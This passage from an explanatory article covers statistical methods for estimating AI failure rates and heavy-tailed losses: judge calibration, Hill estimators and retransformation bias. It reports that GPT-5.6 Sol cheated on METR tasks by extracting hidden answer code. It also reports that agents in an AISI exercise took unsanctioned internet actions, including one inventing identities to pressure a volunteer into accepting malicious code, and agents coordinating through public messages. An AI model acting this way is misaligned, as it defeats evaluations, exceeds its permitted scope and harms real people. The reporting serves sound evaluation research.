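In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the noise by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They keep the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence cut mean squared error by up to roughly 30% compared with the best alternative. At best, that makes the typical error about 16% smaller, which is useful but would hardly help the chatbot's evaluator.

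A better remedy for rare failures is to have people read every flagged output. They would find the 90 real failures among the 1,090 flags, and dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives 100 failures per million outputs. This estimate no longer depends on the false-positive rate, but it still depends on sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the ten missed failures are among nearly a million unflagged outputs. An evaluator can test the judge on known failures, but those may be easier to spot than naturally occurring ones.

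Comparing two models is riskier than measuring one, because evaluators are tempted to calibrate the judge once and reuse the result for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions answered by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, measuring the judge's quality as J, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. With a shared calibration, one of the biology comparisons confidently ranked the two models in the wrong order. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

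Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a correction. This is sensible for ordinary accuracy scores but too weak for rare failures. The chatbot's judge has a high J, 0.899. Suppose a new release cuts the true failure rate from 1 to 0.5 in 10,000, but its wordier answers raise the judge's false-positive rate from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000. J barely changes, yet the old calibration would put the new release's failure rate at 2.7 in 10,000, nearly three times its predecessor's.

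### Runs in which the model cheated

Sometimes everyone agrees on what happened and the dispute is about how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

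| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Discarding runs also requires assuming that the missing runs would have turned out like the others. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve, which seems plausible, discarding those runs removes failures and makes the model look more capable than it is.

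How to count runs in which the model cheated depends on what is being estimated. A customer who needs working software should count a cheating run as a failure. Someone estimating the most the model could do might find that too strict, since the model could perhaps have solved some of the tasks honestly. If the goal is to estimate how often the model breaks the rules, the cheating runs are the failures, so discarding them would leave a failure rate of zero.

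METR's standard rule, which predates this test, counts cheating as failure and gives a figure of 11.3 hours. METR also published the other two figures and said that none of the three was a robust measurement. That was good practice, because a reader who saw only one figure would not have known that the scoring rule could change it more than twentyfold.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Counting is also difficult when one failure leads to another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cyber-security exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found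 no resulting harm.

The 19 actions came from only ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. An evaluator who treated the actions as independent would report 19 in 122, or 16%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 23%. Counting runs instead gives 10 in 122, or 8%, with an interval of about 4% to 15%. The 8% pools seven models and matches none of their individual rates, which were 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five.

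The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity. At the extreme, if one agent's behaviour set off all the rest, the exercise contains one independent event in 122 runs, and the interval for the rate of such events is about 0.02% to 4.5%.

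Clustering makes the estimated rate more uncertain, but all of the actions still happened. To estimate expected loss, an evaluator should add up the harm within each connected group of runs and treat the group as one observation. Deleting the later actions as duplicates would understate the loss, because an agent that recruits others can do more damage than one that acts alone.

### Whether a misconfigured test produces evidence

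In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. A developer could argue that these runs should be treated as recording errors. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed open internet access, so the conditions differed from public use. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

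The fourth step of the procedure helps distinguish recording errors from real failures. If a bug in the test software reports that an agent deleted a database that never existed, the failure corresponds to nothing in deployment, and the evaluator should remove it. But users often set impossible tasks because of typing errors, missing files or expired passwords, so an agent's failure on such a task is representative even if the tester set it by accident.

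An estimate can still give a real failure the wrong weight. Business surveys have a similar problem with what Favre Martinoz and colleagues call stratum jumpers, firms that an outdated register puts in the wrong category. If a large firm is listed among small ones, the figure it reports is correct, but the survey may multiply that figure as if the firm represented many others.

Suppose half of the runs in a test use tasks that are impossible by mistake, and the agent does something harmful in 20% of those runs but in only 0.1% of the rest. The pooled rate is about 10%. If one deployment task in 100 is impossible, reweighting the runs to match gives an expected rate of 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. Keeping the faulty runs at full weight makes the estimate more than 30 times too high, and deleting them makes it about a third of what it should be. Reweighting requires an estimate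 of how common impossible tasks are in real use, which can't be obtained from the test but might be obtained from deployment logs.

Adjusting for how the agent understood its situation is harder. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model thought they were part of an exercise, the behaviour might be rarer in deployment, though an agent could make the same mistake there.

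### Incident databases

Public records of real incidents contain all of these errors, because the records come largely from news reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, the assessed count of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite entries account for almost all of the increase. One was an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is a count of people in distress rather than chatbot failures.

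Duplicates had a similar effect in a second database, run by the OECD. It had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates.

Even an incident count without recording errors depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often that use does harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the last two from usage figures. They estimated that harmful responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are rough and extend OpenAI's data to every chatbot, but they suggest that the rate per conversation was falling while the incident counts in the databases rose steeply.

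Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents and warn that their data are probably unrepresentative. The databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harms that build up slowly. When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case, as with a user whom a chatbot had persuaded to put down a dog. That is reasonable for a catalogue of possible harms, but anyone who treated the entries as actual losses would overstate the average loss.

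Reporting bias can also change the apparent shape of the tail. Suppose losses follow the Pareto law with α = 1.5, and the chance that a loss of size x reaches the news is proportional to x^0.4, rising from 1% at $100 to 100% at $10 million. The density of real losses falls as x^(−2.5), so over that range the density of reported losses falls as x^(−2.5) × x^(0.4) = x^(−2.1), as in a Pareto law with α = 1.1. A database of the milder agent's failures would then look like one of the more dangerous agent's failures over that range, even if every entry were correct.

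## Testing whether a few events dominate the data

An evaluator who has verified the extreme records still needs to know how much the estimate depends on them, and how much it may depend on larger losses that did not occur in the test. Five checks help, listed here from the quickest to the most exact. The worked figures use 100 failures from the agent-task example, about the number that a test of 10,000 tasks produces.

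### Removing the largest loss

The quickest check is to recompute the mean without the largest loss. If n losses add up to S and the largest is M, the mean changes from S/n to (S − M)/(n − 1), and the largest loss's share of the total is M/S. The exponential distribution is a good baseline for this share because its tail is thin. Each time a threshold rises by a fixed amount, the chance of a loss exceeding it falls by the same factor. Among 100 losses, the largest typically makes up about 5% of the total if the losses are exponential, 10% for the agent with α = 1.5, and 19% for the agent with α = 1.1.

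It is a clear warning when the largest loss makes up a large share of the estimate, as the million-dollar entry did in the earlier logging example, at 95%. A small share offers little reassurance, because removing a loss from the sample can't reveal rarer, larger losses that were never in it. At α = 1.1, a typical test gives a mean of about $490 per failure, or $400 without the largest loss. An evaluator could take a drop of less than a fifth as a sign that the estimate is fairly solid, although the true mean is $1,100.

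### The largest loss as data accumulate

The second check follows the same share as the number of losses grows:

R(n) = max(x₁, …, xₙ) / (x₁ + … + xₙ).

If the mean is finite, R(n) approaches zero, because no single loss can keep pace with the total. If the mean is infinite, it doesn't. Squaring every loss first gives the same test for the variance. These are typical values, with the largest loss at its median and the others at their average below it:

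| Number of failures | Exponential | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.9 (infinite mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.4% | 5% | 17% |

The share in the exponential column collapses at once, so this check separates thin tails from heavy ones well, but it is poor at showing whether a heavy-tailed mean is finite. At α = 0.9, where the mean is infinite, the share also falls at first and levels off only near 14%. Someone who watched it drop from 27% to 20% over 10,000 failures might well expect it to reach zero.

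The ratio also jumps whenever a new record arrives, and with a heavy tail the new record can be far above the old one. *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, a summary of research at Resources for the Future, gives the example of US hurricanes. Hurricane Andrew held the record at $41.5 billion until Katrina cost $91 billion, in 2011 dollars. Under a Pareto law, a new record is more than double the old one with probability 2^(−α), which is 35% at α = 1.5 and 47% at α = 1.1. Since the jumps depend on the order of the tasks, an evaluator should shuffle the tasks and redraw the plot a few times, unless the agent changed during the test.

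### Two plots and what they can hide

A survival plot shows the share of losses that exceed each size, with both axes logarithmic. The evaluator ranks the losses from largest to smallest and plots rank/n against size, so that the tenth largest of 100 losses sits at a height of 10%. For a Pareto law, taking logarithms of the exceedance probability gives

ln P(X > x) = α ln m − α ln x,

which is a straight line with slope −α. A thinner tail bends downward.

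Many distributions look straight on logarithmic axes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a widely used guide to these methods, compares samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all above the same minimum, and reports that all three looked roughly straight. The power law had a density exponent of 2.5, so its tail index was 1.5, the same as the milder agent's. Measuring the slope by regression instead of by eye doesn't necessarily help. Several common versions of regression gave biased slopes in the paper's tests, and their calculated margins of error didn't reflect the bias.

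The mean-excess plot is more sensitive to the tail. For each threshold u, it shows the average amount by which the losses above u exceed it:

e(u) = average of (X − u) over the losses with X > u.

Pareto losses above u have a mean of αu/(α − 1), so their mean excess over u is e(u) = u/(α − 1). Plotted against u, this is a straight line with a slope of 2 at α = 1.5 and 10 at α = 1.1. The plot is flat for exponential losses, and for lognormal losses it rises less and less steeply.

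The mean excess plot fails when the tail is very heavy. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) looks for a straight line only when the mean is finite, because the mean excess e(u) is otherwise infinite at every threshold u. An evaluator can still draw the plot when the mean is infinite, because the average of a finite sample is always finite. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) adds that the plotted averages have normally distributed errors only for α above 2, a condition neither agent meets. It proposes a substitute for the mean excess that exists for every distribution.

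In a test with 100 failures and α = 1.1, about eight losses exceed $1,000, and the true mean excess over $1,000 is $10,000. But in 57% of such tests no loss exceeds $11,000, so the measured mean excess is below $10,000. The mean excess plot then makes the tail look thinner than it is.

### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator gives the tail index as a number. Take a threshold h and the k losses above it. Under the Pareto law,

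P(ln(X/h) > t) = P(X > he^t) = e^(−αt),

so the logarithms of the ratios X/h follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Averaging them and inverting the result gives the estimate:

α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/h) + … + ln(x_k/h)].

The average of k exponential values has a relative standard error of 1/√k, so the standard error of α̂ is about α/√k. The estimator works well for heavy-tailed losses because their logarithms have a thin tail. It is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the observed losses most probable. Taleb recommends maximum likelihood for the parameters of heavy-tailed distributions in *Doing Statistics Under Fat Tails*, and warns against using their sample means.

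For the milder agent, all 100 failures lie above h = $100, so the standard error of α is 1.5/√100 = 0.15 and the 95% interval is 1.5 ± 0.29, or 1.21 to 1.79. This estimate of α is fairly precise, but the resulting estimate of the mean is much less so, because the mean, αm/(α − 1), rises steeply as α approaches 1. The interval for α implies a mean loss between about $226 and $585, while the true value is $300.

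For the other agent, the interval for the tail index is 1.1 ± 0.22, or 0.88 to 1.32. The upper end implies a mean of about $416, while any value of 1 or below implies an infinite mean. Reliably distinguishing a tail index of 1.1 from 1 takes about 465 failures, or 46,500 tasks.

These figures assume the best case, in which every failure follows the Pareto law from the minimum upward. Real losses usually follow it only above some threshold, if at all, and the evaluator has to choose that threshold. Setting it too low distorts the estimate by including losses that don't follow the law, while setting it too high leaves few losses to estimate from. A common method is the Hill plot, which shows α̂ at every threshold so that the evaluator can look for a range where it is stable. Two cruder rules are to keep the largest √n losses or the largest tenth. With 100 failures, both rules keep ten, and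 the interval for the milder agent widens to 1.5 ± 0.93, which includes values that imply an infinite mean and values that imply a finite variance.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* recommends choosing the threshold at which the fitted law lies closest to the observed survival curve. This keeps evaluators from choosing a threshold because it gives a more convenient answer. But in a deliberately difficult simulation, the method needed about 1,000 losses above the true threshold to estimate that threshold well. An agent that fails on 1% of its tasks would have to run at least 100,000 tasks to produce that many.

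### Why the usual margin of error fails

The standard 95% interval for a mean is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the errors of averages approach a bell curve. The ordinary form of that theorem requires a finite variance, and when α is below 2 the variance is infinite. Any sample still gives a value for s, but that value grows without limit as more data arrive.

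The sample mean also converges more slowly. For α between 1 and 2, its typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1) once n is large, instead of the usual n^(−1/2). Halving the error takes four times as much data at the usual rate, eight times at α = 1.5, and 2,048 times at α = 1.1.

A test without a very large loss has both a low mean and a low standard deviation (s), so its 95% interval is narrow and centered too low. At α = 1.1, the typical test has a mean of $490 and an s of about $1,140, which gives an interval of roughly $270 to $710, well below the true mean of $1,100. At α = 1.5, the same calculation gives about $200 to $340, which does contain the true mean of $300, but the evaluator can't rely on the interval to contain the true mean 95% of the time.

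The t-statistic is the error of the mean divided by its estimated standard error, and its distribution converges to a limit as the sample grows. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026), a paper on trade statistics, shows that in its setting this limit is not a bell curve when the tail index is between 1 and 2. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the bell curve, so it is wrong there.

The bootstrap, which many analysts would use to avoid assuming a bell curve, doesn't work for the mean when the variance is infinite. K. B. Athreya proved this in 1987, and *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) restates the result. To use the bootstrap, analysts draw n losses at random from the n observed ones, with repeats allowed, compute the mean, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies. When the variance is infinite, the spread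 of these resampled means does not approach the true spread of the sample mean, even with unlimited data.

The reason is that resamples vary in how many times they include the largest loss. A resample of the same size as the original has about a 37% chance of omitting it, the same chance of including it once, and a 26% chance of including it twice or more. This hardly matters when the tail is thin. In the logging example, if the million-dollar loss was real, the resampled estimates would form clumps near $5.50, $105.50 and $205.50 per task. These positions depend on the one large loss that happened to occur, and they would be different in a second test. If the test contained no such loss, no resample would contain one either.

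Drawing smaller resamples is a partial remedy. *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) recommends resamples of size m, where m grows with the sample size n but m/n shrinks toward zero. The largest loss then rarely appears twice in a resample, and the resamples behave more like fresh samples. This guarantee applies to large samples. With 100 failures, resamples of ten would avoid most repeats but still contain nothing larger than the largest observed loss.

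How much are 100 heavy-tailed losses worth, then? Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure for this. Let D(n) be the average absolute distance between the sum of n losses and its expected value. Taleb defines κ by

D(n)/D(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ)).

For a bell curve, κ is 0 and D grows as √n. At κ = 1, D grows as fast as n, so averaging doesn't help. Taleb treats a κ above 0.15 as a sign that the bell-curve approximation is unreliable. For 100 Pareto losses, κ is 0.63 at α = 1.5 and still 0.21 at α = 4, where the variance is finite. So a finite variance doesn't guarantee that the usual interval works in a sample of ordinary size.

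The error of an average is D(n)/n, which shrinks as n^(−(1 − κ)/(2 − κ)). Setting this equal to the bell curve's n^(−1/2) shows that 100 failures at α = 1.5 estimate the mean about as precisely as 12 observations from a bell curve with the same average deviation. At α = 1.25, the heaviest tail in Taleb's table, 100 failures are equivalent to between five and six such observations.

Taleb's published figures are larger, but they come from a conversion formula that doesn't follow from the definition of κ. He reports that a Pareto sample with α = 3 needs 543 observations to match 30 from a bell curve, while the definition gives about 60. For the "80/20" Pareto law, with α near 1.14, he reports needing over a billion times as many observations as for the bell curve. By the definition, matching 30 would take roughly a million observations. Most evaluations still can't collect that many, so the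 practical conclusion doesn't change.

### Telling a power law from a lognormal

Everything above assumes that losses follow a Pareto law, but a lognormal can look very similar. On logarithmic axes, a lognormal's survival curve bends downward instead of following the Pareto's straight line. If the logarithms of the losses are widely spread, though, the curve bends so slowly that a small sample covers only a nearly straight piece of it.

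A lognormal distribution can be matched to the agent with α = 1.1 by keeping only the part above $100 and setting its centre so that one loss in 100 exceeds $6,579 in both. If the lognormal's logarithms have a standard deviation of 3 before the cutoff, the two survival curves are never more than about six percentage points apart. Chance alone typically produces a widest gap of about nine points between 100 observed losses and their own true curve. Yet the lognormal has a mean of $633 instead of $1,100, and its chance of producing a loss above $1 million in 10,000 failures is about 3% instead of 33%.

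*Power-law distributions in empirical data* describes two formal tests. The first fits a power law to the data, measures the widest gap between the fitted curve and the data, and simulates many samples from the fitted law to see how often their gap is wider. If at most 10% have a wider gap, the analyst rejects the power law. In the paper's simulations with 100 observations or fewer, the test on average did not reject the power law for samples from any of the three distributions tried, so passing it with a small sample is only weak evidence of a power law.

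The second is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each of two fitted curves. Choosing the likelier curve led to many mistakes at moderate sample sizes. Mistakes fell to a few per thousand when the analyst also required the difference to be statistically significant, because the analyst could then leave a case undecided. An undecided result is useful to a safety evaluator because it means the estimate should come with results from both curves.

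No data could rule out every lognormal. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) points out that the power law is a limiting case of a lognormal cut off below some minimum. A test can only reject lognormals that differ noticeably from that limit.

Taleb concludes that the choice between the two matters little in practice, because a lognormal with widely spread logarithms behaves like a power law. That seems right for deciding whether to trust a sample mean, which would be unreliable under either curve, but wrong for estimating losses beyond the data. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* warns that curves which fit the observed range equally well can give enormously different predictions for rare events such as major earthquakes. The chances of 3% and 33% above are an example.

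### What is known about the distribution of AI harms

These checks need a list of losses measured in one unit, such as dollars. The public evidence on AI mostly consists of something else.

The July 2026 insurance report by Trout and colleagues comes closest to measuring losses in money. It found that incidents per unit of use appeared to fall while the largest losses rose. Its indices combine very different kinds of event, so it is not entirely clear what the apparent fall reflects. Its warning that losses could become heavy-tailed is a forecast, not a measured tail index.

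Growth in the largest loss is weak evidence of a heavier tail, because the largest of n Pareto losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α) even if the tail never changes. Trout and colleagues' incident index roughly quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, which alone would make the largest loss about 2.5 times as large at α = 1.5 and 3.5 times as large at α = 1.1. The solar company's lost contracts exceed the Air Canada refund by a far larger factor, but these two cases were chosen as illustrations, and the solar company's figure comes from its own lawsuit.

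Lawsuits will probably put dollar figures on more AI losses. Trout and colleagues count about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, 140% more than the year before, and expect that wrongful-death cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Court records will still be a poor sample of AI losses, because few people sue over $100. A Hill estimate can still work without the small losses if the list is complete above some threshold. But the chance that a loss reaches court probably keeps rising with its size, even among large losses, which would distort the tail just as selective news reporting does.

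Insurers' claims would be better data because they cover ordinary losses as well as spectacular ones, but the AI losses among them are hard to find. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in existing cyber, liability and other policies that neither mention nor price it. Insurers may well record a claim under such a policy as a data loss or a professional error. Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database that would combine public records with insurers' private ones.

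The MIT AI Incident Tracker has far more cases, but it rates their severity only on an ordered scale. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. If each step up the scale doubles the harm, those ten incidents together did about a seventh as much harm as the 1,166. If each step multiplies it by ten, they did about 86 times as much. The ratings fit either assumption, so they can't show whether a few events dominate.

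*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses these ratings to compute concentration indices, which measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five rating levels. They do not measure how much of the harm comes from a few incidents, though they could easily be misread that way. Environmental harm has the highest value on the main index, 0.461, because nearly all incidents received the same low rating. The formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same rating, and a separate score in the paper places environmental ratings at the bottom of the scale. According to the paper, high values do not imply greater severity.

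The rankings also depend on the data. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) introduced that separate score, which rises as ratings cluster towards the top of the scale. Political and physical harms scored highest on incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection. On the MIT ratings for direct harm, malicious content ranks first, and harms to democracy and physical harms rank sixth and seventh of ten. Differences in categories and annotators could explain much of this discrepancy. The paper cites earlier work in which curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings.

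*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fitted a power law to the number of reports per incident, with an exponent of about 2.53. This exponent describes media attention rather than damage, so it should not be used in a formula for expected loss. A chatbot's insult to a celebrity can attract a hundred reports and do little damage, while a company that loses millions to a faulty agent may not disclose it.

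The 2.53 estimate is uncertain even as a measure of attention. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether it is the tail index or the density exponent. If it is the density exponent, the tail index is 1.53 and the variance is infinite. About 3.5% of the incidents, or 1,900, have more than 20 reports. If a pure power law held from there upward, the largest incident would typically have about 450 reports with a tail index of 2.53, and about 3,500 with 1.53. The largest incident in the data has 151. The software that grouped the reports considered at most 150 candidates per search, so this limit may have cut off the tail.

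These sources don't establish whether AI losses resemble the agent with α = 1.5, the agent with α = 1.1, or a distribution with no finite mean. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* cites a proof that, for Pareto losses with an infinite mean, spreading the same total exposure over several independent risks is worse than holding one. If AI losses were like this, insurers would make their position worse by pooling risks, which is how insurance normally works.

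By the Hill formula, about 55 independent dollar losses from one kind of agent would be enough to distinguish α = 1.5 from α = 1.1, if they are a complete record of losses above a threshold where the Pareto law holds. Independence may be the hardest condition to meet. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could cause all 55 losses.

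## Taking logarithms and other transformations

The tail index is easier to estimate than the mean because the logarithms of Pareto losses have a thin tail. Many analysts also average the logarithms themselves. The logarithm of a $1 million loss is 13.8 and that of a $100 loss is 4.6, so the larger failure counts three times as much as the smaller one instead of 10,000 times as much. The average stabilizes quickly, and raising e to that power converts it back into dollars, but the result is not the mean loss.

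It is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n losses. For losses of $100 and $10,000, the geometric mean is $1,000 and the ordinary mean is $5,050. The geometric mean is always the lower of the two unless all the losses are equal. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a curve that bends downward, and for any such curve the average of its values lies below its value at the average:

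E[ln X] ≤ ln E[X].

Raising e to the power of each side gives the geometric mean on the left and the ordinary mean on the right.

For Pareto losses, ln(X/m) averages 1/α, so the geometric mean is m × e^(1/α). In the agent-task example, this is $195 at α = 1.5, where the true mean is $300, and $248 at α = 1.1, where the true mean is $1,100. Collecting more failures doesn't close the gap. At α = 1.1, about 95% of tests with 100 failures would give a geometric mean between $210 and $300. That range is narrow enough to look reassuring, but all of it is below a third of the expected severity. *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* likewise notes that comparing average medical spending on a transformed scale is more precise and robust, but doesn't directly compare averages in the original units.

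The geometric mean can even move in the opposite direction from the expected loss. Suppose a new release of the agent with α = 1.5 lowers the minimum loss from $100 to $70 but also lowers α to 1.1. The geometric mean falls by 11%, from $195 to $174, while the expected loss rises from $300 to $770.

### Converting back to dollars

Retransformation means turning a result computed on transformed data back into the original units, and doing it properly requires a correction. The best-known correction assumes that the losses are lognormal. If their logarithms follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the mean loss is

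exp(μ + σ²/2).

The logarithms of Pareto losses have μ = ln m + 1/α and σ² = 1/α², so an evaluator who applied the formula to the agent-task example would get $243 at α = 1.5 and $375 at α = 1.1. Both are too low because the losses aren't lognormal. The size of the error comes from an exact series for the Pareto mean:

ln(mean/m) = 1/α + 1/(2α²) + 1/(3α³) + …

The lognormal formula keeps only the first two terms. The terms it drops shrink more slowly when α is smaller, so the formula underestimates the mean by a fifth at α = 1.5 and by two thirds at α = 1.1.

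A square root is a gentler transformation than a logarithm. Averaging the square roots of the losses and then squaring the result also gives a figure below the mean, but a less extreme one at α = 1.5 and α = 1.1 alike:

| Quantity per failure | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $159 | $188 |
| Geometric mean | $195 | $248 |
| Average square root, squared | $225 | $336 |
| Lognormal formula | $243 | $375 |
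| True mean | $300 | $1,100 |

Squaring the mean of the square roots underestimates the mean loss, and adding the variance of the square roots corrects this exactly. At α = 1.1 the variance is $764 of the $1,100 mean, so the correction is larger than the $336 it is added to, and it depends on the largest losses.

Duan (1983) proposed a correction that assumes no particular distribution, called the smearing estimator. The analyst takes each loss's residual, which is the distance between its logarithm and the fitted value, raises e to that power, and averages the results. Multiplying the converted prediction by this average, the smearing factor, gives the estimate. When there are no explanatory variables, the fitted value is the same for every loss. Call it μ̂. Then

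exp(μ̂) × (1/n) Σ exp(ln xᵢ − μ̂) = (1/n) Σ xᵢ.

The two factors of exp(μ̂) cancel, leaving the sample mean. Smearing also gives the sample mean with square roots or any other transformation that can be undone. In the typical test with 100 failures at α = 1.1, it therefore gives the same $490 as plain averaging.

### Evidence from health costs

Smearing does make a difference in a regression, where the analyst wants to know how losses vary with factors such as task length or the tools an agent may use. A log regression has the form ln y = xβ + ε, where y is the loss, x holds the explanatory variables, β their effects and ε the error. The expected loss is then exp(xβ) × E[exp(ε)], and the smearing factor estimates E[exp(ε)] from all the observations together.

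Health economists have tested this approach most thoroughly, because medical bills are skewed and many people have none. Duan reported that smearing is usually nearly as efficient as methods that assume the right distribution, and that on medical spending it could beat methods whose assumed distribution was nearly right. Duan et al. compared models of the demand for medical care by fitting them on one part of the data and forecasting the other. A model whose distributional assumptions were closer to the data, and which used a nonparametric correction, had lower squared error than simpler models. Outliers threw off some of the simpler models, and others relied on a distribution the data didn't follow.

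Later work was less encouraging. Manning and Mullahy (1999), in *Estimating Log Models*, simulated data with common defects and compared log regression with generalized linear models. Log regression describes the average of the logarithms, E[ln y], whereas a generalized linear model with a log link describes the logarithm of the average cost, ln E[y], and so needs no retransformation. Skewness, heavy tails and unequal spread caused appreciable bias in some methods and large losses of precision in others. Manning, Basu and Mullahy (2003), in *Generalized Modeling Approaches to Risk Adjustment of Skewed Outcomes Data*, say that the earlier study found no method that was always best, or even always a close second. They add that generalized linear models tend to be imprecise when the data are heavy-tailed even on the log scale, and that log regression fits such data more precisely if there are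 no other problems.

In the largest comparison, *A quasi‐Monte‐Carlo comparison of parametric and semiparametric regression methods*, Jones, Lomas and colleagues (2015) used the real annual costs of 6.16 million English hospital patients, which averaged £2,610. They randomly split the patients into two halves, fitted 16 models to repeated samples from one half, and checked the predictions on the other. With samples of 5,000 patients, log regression overpredicted by £141 on average, or about 5%, even though its smearing factor varied with the patient's characteristics. The average error was 11 pence for square-root regression and less than £2 for regression on untransformed costs, though the latter had larger errors for individual patients. Among the patients with the highest predicted costs, log models overpredicted and square-root models underpredicted, so the square-root model's near-zero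 average error partly reflects errors cancelling out.

An evaluator of AI agents can't assume that these results carry over, because hospital costs have a much thinner tail than the losses in the agent-task example. The most expensive of the 6.16 million patients cost about 540 times the median. Among the same number of Pareto losses with α = 1.5, the largest would typically be about 27,000 times the median. The data simulated by Manning and colleagues also have thinner tails than the agent-task losses. Kurtosis, a common measure of tail heaviness, is 3 for a bell curve. For the logarithms of the data, it is about 5 in their heaviest-tailed case and 9 for Pareto losses, whatever the value of α.

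### When the spread differs between groups

Using a single smearing factor assumes that the errors are equally spread for all tasks. Suppose an operator pools failures from two kinds of task in equal numbers, and losses have α = 1.5 in one group and α = 1.1 in the other. A log regression with a term for the group would estimate the two geometric means, $195 and $248. The correct smearing factors are 1.54 for the first group and 4.43 for the second, but pooling the residuals gives about 2.99 for both. The predicted means are then $582 and $741, while the true means are $300 and $1,100. An operator who set prices from these predictions would overcharge for the safer tasks by 94% and undercharge for the more dangerous ones by a third.

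The same error affects estimates of how strongly something influences losses. In one of Manning and colleagues' simulations, an explanatory variable x runs from 0 to 1, its coefficient in the log regression is 1, and the variance of the errors is 1 + x. The average outcome is proportional to exp(x + (1 + x)/2), so it rises about 4.5-fold over the range of x. A log regression with one smearing factor would give a rise of only 2.7-fold. Ai and Norton (2000), in *Standard errors for the retransformation problem with heteroscedasticity*, point out that for this reason a variable can have a significant effect in dollars but not on the logarithms, or the reverse. A safeguard that prevents the worst failures but doesn't change typical ones could easily have a significant effect only in dollars. Ai and Norton derive standard errors for the retransformed results, but their formula for smearing includes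 the variance of the losses in dollars, which is infinite at both values of α in the agent-task example.

In *lnskew question*, a post on a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, Manning (2002) suggests computing a separate smearing factor for each category if the spread differs between categories. If the spread varies with a continuous quantity or with several quantities at once, one alternative is a generalized linear model with a log link. Separate factors would correct the operator's prices on average. But if group is the only variable in the regression, separate smearing returns each group's sample mean, which brings back the problem of missing large losses in both groups.

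### Tasks that cost nothing

In the agent-task example, 99% of tasks succeed and cost nothing, and zero has no logarithm. A common workaround is to add a constant c to every loss, average ln(x + c), convert back and subtract c. The choice of c looks like a technicality, but it largely determines the answer. These are the results for the expected loss per task, with unlimited data:

| Constant added | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
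|---|---|---|
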